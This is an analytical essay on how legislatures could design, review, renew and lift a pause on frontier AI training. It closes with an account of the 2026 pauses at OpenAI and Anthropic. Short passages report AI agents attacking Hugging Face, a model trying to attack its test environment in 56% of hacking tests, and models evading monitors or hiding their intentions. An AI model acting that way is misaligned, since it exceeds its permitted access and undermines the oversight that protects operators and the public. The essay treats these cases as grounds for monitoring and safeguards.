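Governments can often impose a precautionary restriction with little evidence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt AI development although nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous system would need. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They suggest requiring far more evidence to lift the halt than to impose it. The alignment field would need a years-long record of solving its problems, and there would need to be an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring.

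The earlier formula explains some of this difference without any special rule for lifting. With a 99-to-1 ratio of harms, the threshold is a 1% probability of danger. If researchers initially estimate the probability at 10%, a legislature can impose the restriction immediately, but to justify lifting it, the legislature needs evidence that cuts the odds of danger by a factor of 11. The threshold is the same for imposing and lifting, and lifting needs more evidence only because the initial estimate is well above it. Lowering the threshold as well, to be careful, would count the severity of the harm twice.

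Governments should be cautious about lifting a restriction for two reasons. First, the decision may be hard to reverse, since a government that changes its mind can stop the next training run but may be unable to recover a dangerous model that somebody has already copied. Second, developers have a conflict of interest, so favourable evidence from them should meet higher standards of independence and disclosure. These standards require better evidence but do not change the acceptable level of risk.

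A demanding test may be impossible to pass while the restriction prevents the necessary experiments. Years of success in aligning weaker systems would not show that the same methods work on superintelligence, and under the draft treaty nobody could train a system to find out. Waiting can also increase the danger. AI Futures warns that unused chips could accumulate during an international halt and allow a very fast jump in capability when it ends, a problem known as compute overhang.

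Scher and colleagues also suggest that world leaders may want to require solutions to problems such as unemployment before lifting the halt. Those problems may be good reasons to regulate AI, but the halt was justified by a lack of evidence on other questions. If legislators add new reasons later, the restriction could continue after the research has succeeded, as it did in Switzerland. Legislators should have to state each new reason openly and adopt a separate rule for it.

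### Lifting criteria for the imaginary pause

The imaginary statute could let the agency approve a training run above 10^27 operations once the following criteria are met.

| Criterion | Test | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's tests can find dangerous models | They detect every one of at least 32 deliberately dangerous models, built in different ways by several teams | Outside statisticians |
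| The developer's safeguards work | Monitors catch all of 300 planted violations, and staff stop the activity within 30 minutes each time | Inspectors from the agency |
| The developer has a sound safety case | It covers training, internal use and theft, and answers a counter-case by a second team | The agency, which publishes its reasons |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The upper end of the agency's estimate of the probability of severe damage is below 1% | The agency makes the estimate; the legislature sets the ceiling |

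The number 32 comes from the earlier requirement that the tests miss fewer than one in eleven dangerous models. Tests that miss one in eleven would have just under a 5% chance of catching 32 in a row. This inference holds only if the 32 models resemble those that become dangerous by accident, so several teams should build them in different ways.

An expert panel, chosen before the results arrive, could advise the agency on its risk estimate but would have no veto. The public has input through the legislature, which sets the 1% ceiling in the statute. The table includes no capability limit because these runs are expected to produce more capable models.

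The moratorium on new licences can have a simpler criterion for lifting. It keeps new developers out while the agency is still learning to assess them, so it could end once the agency has completed one full assessment and has the staff to carry out more. Using the agency's readiness as the criterion makes sense here because the moratorium was imposed partly for lack of a working institution.

The criterion on the agency's own tests is the most likely to keep the pause in place. If the research teams fail to build 32 convincing dangerous models in nine months, or if the tests miss one of them, no developer can resume, however good its own safeguards are.

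## How often to review, and what should trigger an early review

The criteria for lifting the hypothetical pause reflect what legislators believed when they passed the statute, and may go out of date while the pause lasts. Reviewers decide whether to keep or change the criteria, and the legislature has to decide when reviews take place.

### Dates, events and monitoring

Fixed dates are easy to enforce, because anyone can see when officials miss one. But they are not tied to when new evidence arrives, so a review may have nothing new to consider, or an important result may arrive the week after. A review date can also become a deadline only for starting work, as it did in the neonicotinoid review, so a statute should set a deadline for the decision itself.

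An event trigger requires a review after a specified event, such as a cyberattack by an AI system. It allows a faster response than scheduled reviews, but only to events that the drafters thought of and that somebody reports. The company that first learns of an incident may prefer not to report it. Gradual change also doesn't set off the trigger, because no single day's progress counts as an event.

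Continuous monitoring picks up gradual change, but officials can watch the figures without ever deciding anything, as Korea did with the data on Japanese food. The measurements can also stop working. In November 2026, researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, warned in the title of an update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

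It seems best to combine these methods. Officials would monitor a few figures, start a review if any of them crosses a stated threshold, and otherwise make a decision by a fixed date.

### How much can change between reviews

Suppose that AI capability outside the pause doubles every T months. In the D months between two reviews, it grows by a factor of

2^(D/T).

To use this formula, officials need an estimate of T, which usually comes from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks time horizons for hacking tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos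 Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. From METR's data on software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 4.7 months | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold |
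| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |

In November 2025, a legislature choosing annual reviews could have expected outside capability to grow less than threefold between reviews. Three months later, the same calculation gave almost sixfold growth. To keep growth between reviews below a doubling, the interval must be shorter than the doubling time, T, which currently means reviewing about once a quarter.

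These estimates depend heavily on the tasks. AISI has only six that take experts eight hours or more, and few people have attempted them under timed conditions. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which understates what models can do but keeps the results comparable. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

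The review interval depends only on the doubling time, which is still more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low.

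A more serious problem is that a doubled time horizon may not mean doubled capability in any useful sense. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models handle far shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than such trends predict, and that OpenAI's figures grew much more slowly between June and October. METR's November update also found uneven progress. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

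If Naam is right, quarterly reviews are more frequent than necessary. But progress could also speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If T fell from four months to two, outside capability could grow 2.8-fold in a single quarter. An unnecessary review wastes some staff time, while a late one could leave a badly outdated rule in force. It therefore makes sense to start with quarterly reviews and recalculate the interval at each one.

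### What keeps advancing during a pause

As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models. To hold capability constant at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the agency would have to lower the limit from 10^27 operations to about 7.6 × 10^26 after three months and 3.3 × 10^26 after twelve. Even if companies had to spend all their compute on serving customers, AI Futures Project expects they would keep making models cheaper to run and might stockpile training data for later.

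Companies can also keep buying chips. If the owner of the data centre in the earlier example doubled its chips during the pause, a run of 10^27 operations would take less than two months instead of almost four, and inspectors would have half as long to notice a problem and stop it.

Existing models can improve too. AISI found that models did better at simulated attacks on company networks, without further training, when it let them process more text, up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). It thought they would probably improve further beyond that. A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack that no model had managed before. Anyone can download open-weight models and modify them to make such improvements, and no regulator can recall the copies.

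A national pause does not bind foreign developers, although it may slow them down. AI Futures expects that an American pause would hold back Chinese companies because they would have weaker American models to imitate or steal. A doubling time measured before the pause could therefore overstate growth abroad. The agency should measure foreign and open-weight models separately instead of relying on one global trend.

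### What another three months is worth

At each review, officials may have to choose between lifting the restriction now and waiting for better evidence. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed a similar choice about whether to develop a natural area. Development is irreversible, but a planner who waits can still develop later. If the planner expects to learn more, comparing the average benefits of the two options understates the case for waiting. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Henry (1974) independently showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

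Suppose extending the pause by three months would forgo 3 units of benefit, and lifting it wrongly would do 20 units of harm. If there is a 20% chance that evidence from those three months would avert the mistake, waiting prevents an expected 0.20 × 20 = 4 units of harm. That is more than the 3 units forgone, so the pause should continue. If the chance is 10%, waiting prevents only 2 expected units of harm, and the pause should end. The break-even point is 15%.

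The 20% is the product of two probabilities, such as a 25% chance that lifting the restriction is a mistake and an 80% chance that the research would reveal the mistake. If nobody is doing the research, the second probability is zero and waiting has no value, however dangerous the models may be. That would be a reason to start the research, not evidence that the models are safe.

The simple model leaves out false alarms. Suppose that in the 75% of cases where lifting would be right, the research has a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting danger, and that this extends the pause by a year, for a loss of 12 units. The expected loss is 0.75 × 0.10 × 12 = 0.9 units, which reduces the net gain of waiting from 1 unit to 0.1.

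It also treats the loss from waiting as constant. If that loss grew at the same rate as outside capability, 1.7-fold a quarter, it would be about 5 units over the next three months, and waiting again would be worthwhile only if the new evidence had at least a 25% chance of averting the mistake. That chance will probably fall over time, since researchers tend to run the most informative studies first. Waiting once may therefore be sensible even when waiting a second time is not. If good evidence arrives after one month, an early review avoids 2 of the 3 units of loss.

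Keeping the pause may be irreversible too, if the country loses a technological lead that it cannot regain. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, examined pollution that builds up over time and found that the prospect of better science does not always justify more caution now. People who expect to learn more can plan to correct their mistakes later, and so take more risk today. In a standard version of their model, the prospect of learning favours caution only if people dislike risk less than someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. Many economists think people are more averse to risk than that. Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution, so the choice between keeping and lifting the pause depends heavily on which mistake would be harder to undo.

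### Events that justify an early review

The same kind of event can be a reason to tighten a restriction or to ease it.

| Event | When it favours tightening | When it favours easing |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | A model below the limit causes severe damage | Investigators find that a cheap safeguard would have prevented it |
| New result in safety research | A safeguard that regulators relied on fails | Independent teams confirm that a new method works on large models |
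| Progress abroad | A foreign model shows that the danger begins at lower compute | Foreign developers train above the limit, and outside testers can show that the models are safe |
| Failed assumption | The doubling time falls below three months | The doubling time rises above eight months |

Progress abroad is the easiest of these triggers to misuse. A pause has greater drawbacks once a foreign competitor catches up, just as the fracking moratorium did once Russia cut gas supplies. A government that lifts its pause for that reason should admit that it is accepting more risk.

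The legislature should list its assumptions in the statute so that anyone can tell when one fails. The thresholds must also allow for measurement error. METR's new tasks alone reduced its estimated doubling time by about a fifth, so a 10% threshold might trigger a review because the test changed, not because progress sped up. A fall from four months to three is a 25% change, which leaves a small margin if the agency keeps using the same tasks. A trigger based on one model's time horizon would be much less reliable, because that estimate could be off by a factor of 2.3.

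Developers will readily report evidence for lifting a pause, but they need a legal duty to report evidence against it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* argues for one such duty, which would require AI companies to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Outsiders should also be able to request a review if they have evidence that was not considered in the last one. The agency could refuse, but it would have to explain why.

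### What a review must publish

A review should end with a public record that gives the new evidence, the decision and the reasons for it, and the date of the next review. Without this record, outsiders cannot tell whether officials examined anything. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would extend the delay if its safety work had not progressed enough (UNN, 2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or could judge whether the safety work was complete.

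Confidential evidence makes it difficult to publish a full record. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still allowed to say which findings depended on redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A government review should publish a similar list and give the unredacted record to a court or legislative committee, so that an independent body can check the reasoning.

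Some AI risk reports already appear about once a quarter. METR included its risk assessments in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) and *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). OpenAI followed its September 2026 report on research acceleration with another that covers data up to October. AISI has been less regular. It made its 4.7-month estimate internally in February 2026, but by the time it published it, two newer models had outperformed the trend. The EU's AI Act requires a review of its lists only once a year.

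The quarterly reports are not reviews in the legal sense, since no one has to decide anything after reading them. They also depend on the companies' cooperation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the companies decide what access groups like METR get.

### A review schedule for the imaginary pause

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR began its work at Anthropic on 12 August, finished on 29 October and published its findings a week later. Assessing one company therefore took 85 days from start to publication, almost a whole quarter. The agency could hardly do this for every developer every three months, so most of its reviews should be short and rely on figures it already collects.

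| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Every month | The agency publishes its latest capability figures for foreign and open-weight models, and any incidents that developers have reported |
| Months 3, 6 and 9 | A short review compares the figures with the statute's assumptions and decides whether to change the compute limit, the lifting criteria or the review interval |
| Month 9 | The research teams deliver their final report, and a full review begins |
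| Month 11 | The agency publishes its decision on the pause, with its reasons |
| After a listed event | An early review begins within 7 days and ends with a published decision within 30 |

The full review ends a month before the year ends, so the legislature has time to act on it. An early review does not postpone the next scheduled one. Otherwise a developer or an official could put off an awkward review by triggering a minor one shortly before it.

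## Expiry, renewal and lifting in stages

Suppose that 11 months into the hypothetical pause, which was meant to last a year, the agency's research teams have built only 20 of the 32 dangerous models they need to check the tests. The agency can't approve any training run above 10^27 operations, but it hasn't confirmed the danger either. If the legislature does nothing, the statute determines whether the pause lapses or continues.

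### If the legislature does not vote

Legislatures often do nothing, because they are busy or neither side has a majority. If they don't act, a restriction with a sunset clause expires, perhaps while people still need it, while one that continues until somebody lifts it stays in force, perhaps long after anyone needs it.

The formula for the two errors can show how much deadlock is tolerable. If p is again the probability of danger, K the yearly cost of a needless restriction and L the harm of lifting a necessary one, continuing is the better default for a deadlock of n years as long as

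n < (p × L) / ((1 − p) × K).

If L is 99 times K and p is 10%, continuing the restriction is better than letting it lapse unless the deadlock lasts more than 11 years. If p is 2%, the limit is two years. This assumes that nobody learns anything during the deadlock. A rule for quickly re-imposing the restriction matters because it reduces L, which makes a lapse less dangerous.

Under a sunset clause, developers gain from delay because the pause can expire during a long debate or before a late report arrives. If the pause continues by default, delay helps people who oppose AI for other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs. The moratorium on new licences benefits developers who already hold licences, because it keeps competitors out. They may want the pause to end and the moratorium to stay, so the legislature should vote on the two separately.

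### How temporary laws fare at renewal

Sunset clauses are popular partly because they help bills pass. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, cite earlier research suggesting that bills with a sunset clause are more likely to pass. A sceptical legislator can support a restriction more easily if there will be another vote.

That later vote may involve little scrutiny. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) gives examples from British counter-terrorism law. In 2003 only four members of the House of Lords, including the minister, spoke in the debate on renewing powers to detain foreign suspects indefinitely. Thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements. A committee spent 32 minutes considering whether to extend a later set of powers for five years.

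More time would not have been enough without better information. Molloy and colleagues quote the legal scholar Emily Berman, who found that the US Congress had largely relied on incomplete and sometimes misleading information when it debated counter-terrorism laws. Congress was partly to blame because it had not asked for the information it needed to judge whether the policies worked. A legislature that renews an AI pause without having ordered any research would likewise lack the information it needs to judge whether the pause is working.

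Temporary counter-terrorism laws very rarely expire, according to an international study by John Finn that Molloy and colleagues cite. Sixteen sections of the American Patriot Act were due to lapse at the end of 2005, but Congress reauthorised the act several times after very limited evaluation. Legal scholars Kouroutakis and Ranchordas also discuss excessive and unjustified renewal of sunset clauses.

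Temporary laws may be more likely to expire outside emergencies. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament expired. But his findings challenged the idea that temporary laws lead to better regulation, so a law's expiry does not show that anyone evaluated it. Even counter-terrorism powers sometimes lapse. In 2007, Canada's House of Commons refused to extend powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning, and Parliament did not restore them until 2013.

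An AI pause might be harder to renew than a police power. Governments usually want to keep their own powers, and few people lobby for terrorism suspects. A pause would reduce the government's tax revenue, and some of the world's richest companies would oppose it. The counter-terrorism record is therefore better evidence that legislators renew laws carelessly than that they would always renew an AI pause.

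Repeating a review does not guarantee scrutiny either. Many American states adopted laws that would close public agencies unless a review justified keeping them. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, from the think tank Archbridge Institute, suggests that the first reviews probably brought one-time gains, after which agencies learned how to survive them. According to a 1990 survey, twelve states gave up the reviews because of their cost, heavy lobbying and other problems.

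### Waiting out the pause

A fixed end date gives developers a reason to wait instead of producing evidence. Suppose a pause costs a developer $10 million a month, and meeting the lifting criteria would take eight months and cost $100 million. If the pause lapses after twelve months, doing the work lets the developer resume four months early, which saves only $40 million. If the pause continues until the developer meets the criteria, the work pays for itself if the pause would last more than 18 months without it.

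An open-ended pause creates the opposite problem, because the agency has no deadline for finishing its tests. The statute should therefore set a date by which officials must report and justify any renewal, but make developers' permission to train depend on evidence. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) distinguishes clauses that depend on a date from those that depend on a condition, and classifies the conditional ones mainly by how much legal certainty they provide. A developer can plan around a date more easily than around an unfinished test.

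### Who decides, and who has to prove what

The legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, but it may consider the decision only briefly. The agency knows the evidence better, but it will take the blame if it lifts the pause and something goes wrong. A scientific panel can judge whether the evidence is still insufficient, but it has no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. If several countries agree to pause, a treaty body may have to decide, and its voting rule could let a minority keep the restriction in place, as has happened with whaling.

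It makes sense for the panel to report whether the gap in the evidence remains, the agency to recommend what to do, and the legislature to vote. The agency could still approve individual runs without a vote if they met the criteria.

The burden of proof should also be divided according to who can produce the evidence. Developers should have to show that their safeguards work and that their safety case is sound. At each renewal, the agency should have to show that the missing evidence still matters and that the agency has been looking for it. In the example, 12 dangerous models are missing because the agency's research teams have not built them, and no developer can correct that. If developers bore the whole burden, the agency could prolong the pause by failing to do its own research.

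### Making renewal harder

The simplest condition lets the legislature renew the pause only after the agency publishes its findings. Molloy and colleagues recommend that the law set the conditions for a review, for instance by appointing an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature. The law must also specify what the report contains. During the pandemic, British ministers reported every two months on their emergency powers, but the country's equality commission complained that the reports gave minimal detail.

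A missing report is harder to handle. If the pause lapses because the agency failed to publish, the public bears the risk of the agency's neglect, which was Lang's objection to the WTO's rule. If the pause continues, the agency has little reason to publish. An independent reviewer with access to the agency's records could write the report instead, at the agency's expense.

A standard that rises with each renewal would make it harder to prolong a pause by repeating the same excuse. The first renewal might require a report, and the second a new research plan that explains why the old one failed. Later renewals might require an independent panel to confirm that the gap in knowledge still prevents anyone from estimating the danger.

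The highest acceptable probability of severe damage should not rise with time. If the pause began because the legislature would accept at most a 1% probability, raising the limit to 5% at the third renewal would lift the pause because people had grown tired of it. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal has a similar flaw, because if renewal needs 60% of the votes, just over 40% can end the pause whatever the evidence.

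### Could a temporary pause become indefinite?

In a 2023 debate, one opponent of a long AI pause argued that a temporary pause would tend to be extended by default. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no predictable end date that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

On this argument, a pause that requires proof of safety would not end in six months and perhaps not in decades, particularly if AI systems might hide their intentions. Compute overhang would grow with each extension, giving a cautious government another reason to extend the pause again. People who dislike AI for economic or moral reasons would also support extending a pause that others adopted for safety.

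A long pause might also become more intrusive. As training gets cheaper, more people could build an advanced model in secret, and governments would need increasingly thorough surveillance to stop them. The critic thought that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a worldwide police state.

Germany's nuclear moratorium is an example of a temporary measure that lasted. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the government took Germany's seven oldest reactors offline for three months. They never restarted, and the country's last reactors closed in 2023.

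In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two ways a delay could continue without anyone intending it. People fear an immediate danger more than a distant one, so on each launch date they may decide to wait a little longer. Or each successive group of people in charge may be healthy and comfortable enough to prefer waiting. Yearly renewal could also keep a pause going for a long time. If a legislature has a 90% chance of renewing a pause each year, the pause has about a 48% chance of surviving seven renewals.

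Parts of this argument have good replies. The first step assumes that lifting a restriction requires proof of safety, but the criterion could instead be acceptable risk, which can be met. Some temporary bans do end, as the American pause on virus research did. Germany is an imperfect example because it had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, so the accident revived an existing policy as much as it extended a temporary one.

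Competition would also limit a national pause. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and the American government would then face great pressure to resume. Bostrom likewise thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about a dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. AI Futures Project expects international agreements to provide years of additional time, and potentially decades. The risk of an indefinite pause is therefore much greater for a treaty than for the hypothetical statute.

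Governments could slow the fall in training costs by also restricting research on chips and algorithms. This might make police-state surveillance unnecessary, but it would mean banning much more than large training runs.

Supporters of a long pause can also reply that it should last as long as the danger does. An indefinite pause is a mistake only if it continues for reasons unrelated to the danger or does more harm than it prevents. People who disagree about this usually disagree about how likely disaster is, and better expiry rules will not resolve that disagreement.

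### Bostrom's model of how long to wait

Bostrom has tried to calculate the best length for a delay. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His model counts only people alive today. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would cure ageing and disease and raise this to 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone whose risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

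In the simplest version, the choice is between launching now and never launching. Even if a launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone immediately, the average person's life expectancy is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 years without a launch.

The next version lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Each year of waiting makes a launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit from it. Bostrom's equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

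(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. If the initial risk is 20%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

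The optimal wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. Waiting leads to more deaths and adds almost no safety if the research achieves little, and a long wait is unnecessary if the research goes well enough to finish soon.

Bostrom then adds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a precursor to superintelligence that can do most mental work. He expects safety research to move fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In many versions of his model, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. When he includes periodic safety tests, the best plan has no fixed launch date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which supports tying a pause to evidence.

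The model's value judgments are easier to dispute than its mathematics. It leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. The simplest version would also justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since the average life would be longer, and hardly anyone would accept that. Later versions give less value to each extra year of a very long life. Their results are more cautious, but short waits are still common.

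The model also assumes that someone can choose the launch date and act on it. Bostrom says the model doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but his reasoning strengthens the case for a "surgical pause" that begins late, and so weighs against the imaginary pause. This is a serious objection if AI models trained with 10^27 operations are far from dangerous, but the legislature imposed the pause because nobody could tell whether they were.

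### What builds up during a pause

Compute overhang could make the end of a pause its most dangerous moment, because companies could suddenly use all the chips, algorithms and data they had built up.

Suppose that each year a developer doubles its number of chips and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. After a one-year pause, a training run of the same length would be equivalent to using 2 × 3 = 6 times as much compute with the old algorithms. After a three-year pause, the multiple would be 8 × 27 = 216. If the pause slowed the improvement in algorithms to a factor of 1.5 a year, the three-year multiple would be 8 × 1.5³ = 27. These multiples measure training effort, and a model trained with six times the effort is not six times as capable.

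The resulting model might be no more capable than the one developers would have built by then without a pause. But the speed of the change would be a problem because, as Bostrom points out, the world would have had no chance to learn from the weaker systems that would otherwise have come first. In an extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on ordinary consumer hardware, and then nobody could enforce a limit.

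There is little evidence of how large an overhang would be. No one appears to have measured one after an AI pause, and the company pauses of 2026 were too short and narrow to reveal much. AISI found that existing models improve when they process more text, so some progress continues without training, but that finding does not show how much would build up over a year.

The size of the overhang probably depends on what companies expect. If they think a pause will last for years, they will buy fewer chips, and researchers who cannot run large experiments may find fewer improvements. If they know it will end in June, they have good reason to stockpile chips. A fixed end date could therefore make the overhang larger.

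AI Futures Project considers the problem less important for a national pause, which would be short anyway. For an international agreement, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably so that no country could gain by breaking the agreement and using its spare chips.

### Raising the limit in steps

A government can raise the training limit gradually to avoid a sudden jump. A July 2026 essay reported in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends slow, verified scaling instead of a race. Under this proposal, the United States and China would let several companies move slowly towards superintelligence, and the companies would disclose everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

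The agency should account for better algorithms when it sets the size of each step. Suppose it raises the limit every six months and wants each new limit to allow three times the effective training effort of the last. At the rate above, better algorithms alone multiply effective training effort by about 1.7 every six months. The limit should therefore rise only 1.7-fold each time, from 10^27 operations to 1.7 × 10^27, then to 3 × 10^27 and so on. If the agency tripled the limit every six months, effective training effort could grow 27-fold in a year.

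After each step, the agency should hold the limit steady while it studies the new models. A developer with 200,000 chips would need a little over three months for a run of 1.7 × 10^27 operations, which leaves just under three months for the hold. During the hold, the developer could use the model internally under supervision but could not release its weights, since nobody could recall the copies.

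A hold period without incidents, like a series of tests without failures, is weak evidence about rare failures. A failure that happens about once a year has only a 22% chance of occurring in a given three months, so the lifting criteria should apply at every stage.

Holds should probably get longer as models improve. AI Futures Project criticises limits that give capability research a constant share of compute because they add most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

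AI Futures also suggests a limit that rises automatically. Companies could use an AI system for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public could then use a model for months before its developer used it to build the next one. The rule needs no new decision at each step, but it lets the limit rise even when the evidence is bad.

Scher and colleagues' objection to licensed experiments also applies here. If a dangerous capability appears suddenly between two limits, the hold begins only after someone has built the dangerous model. Smaller steps reduce this risk but make the restriction last longer.

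### Re-imposing the restriction

Canada took six years to restore the powers that lapsed in 2007. An agency that finds a dangerous failure in a new model may have only days, so the legislature has to write the rule for re-imposing a limit in advance. Ranchordas similarly recommends "sunrise clauses" for potentially risky forthcoming technologies. These clauses define legal constraints, such as safety measures, for developers to take into account.

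An observable event, such as a model evading its monitors or a safeguard failing an inspection, should trigger an immediate return to the previous limit. To keep that limit in place, the agency would have to publish its evidence within a set time. This would let the agency act on weak evidence for a few weeks without starting another open-ended pause.

Returning to an earlier limit stops the next training run, but the model from the last one can still be used, so the agency also needs power to suspend its use. The rule for fracking in England had the same weakness, since the ground could keep shaking after a company stopped pumping. A strict trigger may also discourage reporting, because companies will be tempted to hide incidents if every reported one stops training. The statute could give a company that reports its own incident a shorter suspension than one that hides it.

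### Expiry and staging rules for the imaginary pause

The following rules would apply from month 12 of the pause.

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| A developer meets all the lifting criteria | It may train up to the first-stage limit of 1.7 × 10^27 operations |
| The legislature votes to renew the pause | The pause continues for six months. The agency must first publish its findings and a new research plan. From the third renewal, an independent panel must also confirm that the evidence is still insufficient |
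| The legislature does not vote | The pause continues for six months, at most twice. The first stage then opens to developers that meet the criteria for safeguards and safety cases, even if the agency has not finished its own tests or risk estimate |
| The agency misses its report | An independent reviewer writes it within 60 days |
| A stage goes well | After the hold, the agency may raise the limit 1.7-fold for developers that meet the criteria again |
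| A listed failure occurs | The agency returns to the previous limit and may suspend the model for 30 days. It may extend either measure only with a published finding |
| The moratorium on new licences | It ends once the agency has completed one full assessment and has enough staff, or at month 18 unless the legislature votes separately to renew it |

The rule for deadlock is a compromise. It could let a developer train a larger model before anyone can estimate the danger, but the model could be only slightly larger, and the developer would need working safeguards and supervision. If these precautions cut the harm of wrongly lifting the pause from 99 to 10 times the pause's yearly cost, and the probability of danger is 10%, the longest tolerable deadlock falls from 11 years to about 13 months, slightly more than the 12 months the rule allows. The reduction to 10 times is a guess, and a legislature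 that thought one bad training run could be catastrophic should make the pause continue until there is a vote.

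## How AI companies ended, or plan to end, their own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own work in 2026 without any rules on expiry or renewal. Each company chose what to stop, set its own condition for resuming and decided when it had met it. The pauses were short and narrow, but they are the only recent evidence of how such conditions work when AI developers apply them.

### OpenAI's summer pause

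After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time. It first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to attack its own research environments to find weaknesses, strengthen the environments and extend its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 August, describes the halt in the past tense, so the public apparently learned of it only after it had ended. The post does not give a test that the new safeguards had to pass, so it is unclear whether the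 halt ended because the safeguards were good enough or because two weeks had passed.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It wanted to use smaller runs to study how its models behaved, check whether the safeguards worked and look for more evidence of alignment. This partly avoids the problem England had with fracking, because the smaller runs could supply some of the missing evidence while the large one stayed on hold. But OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

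OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, ten days after that post. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. The condition for restarting had changed slightly. In mid-August OpenAI had stressed evidence about how its models behave, but when it explained the restart it stressed the security of the environment in which it trains them.

OpenAI did publish some evidence about behaviour at the same time. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests, and the newer Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but the paused run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI did not say that it based the restart on this result. If Astra made no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate of attempts could still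 be as high as 3% by the 3/n rule.

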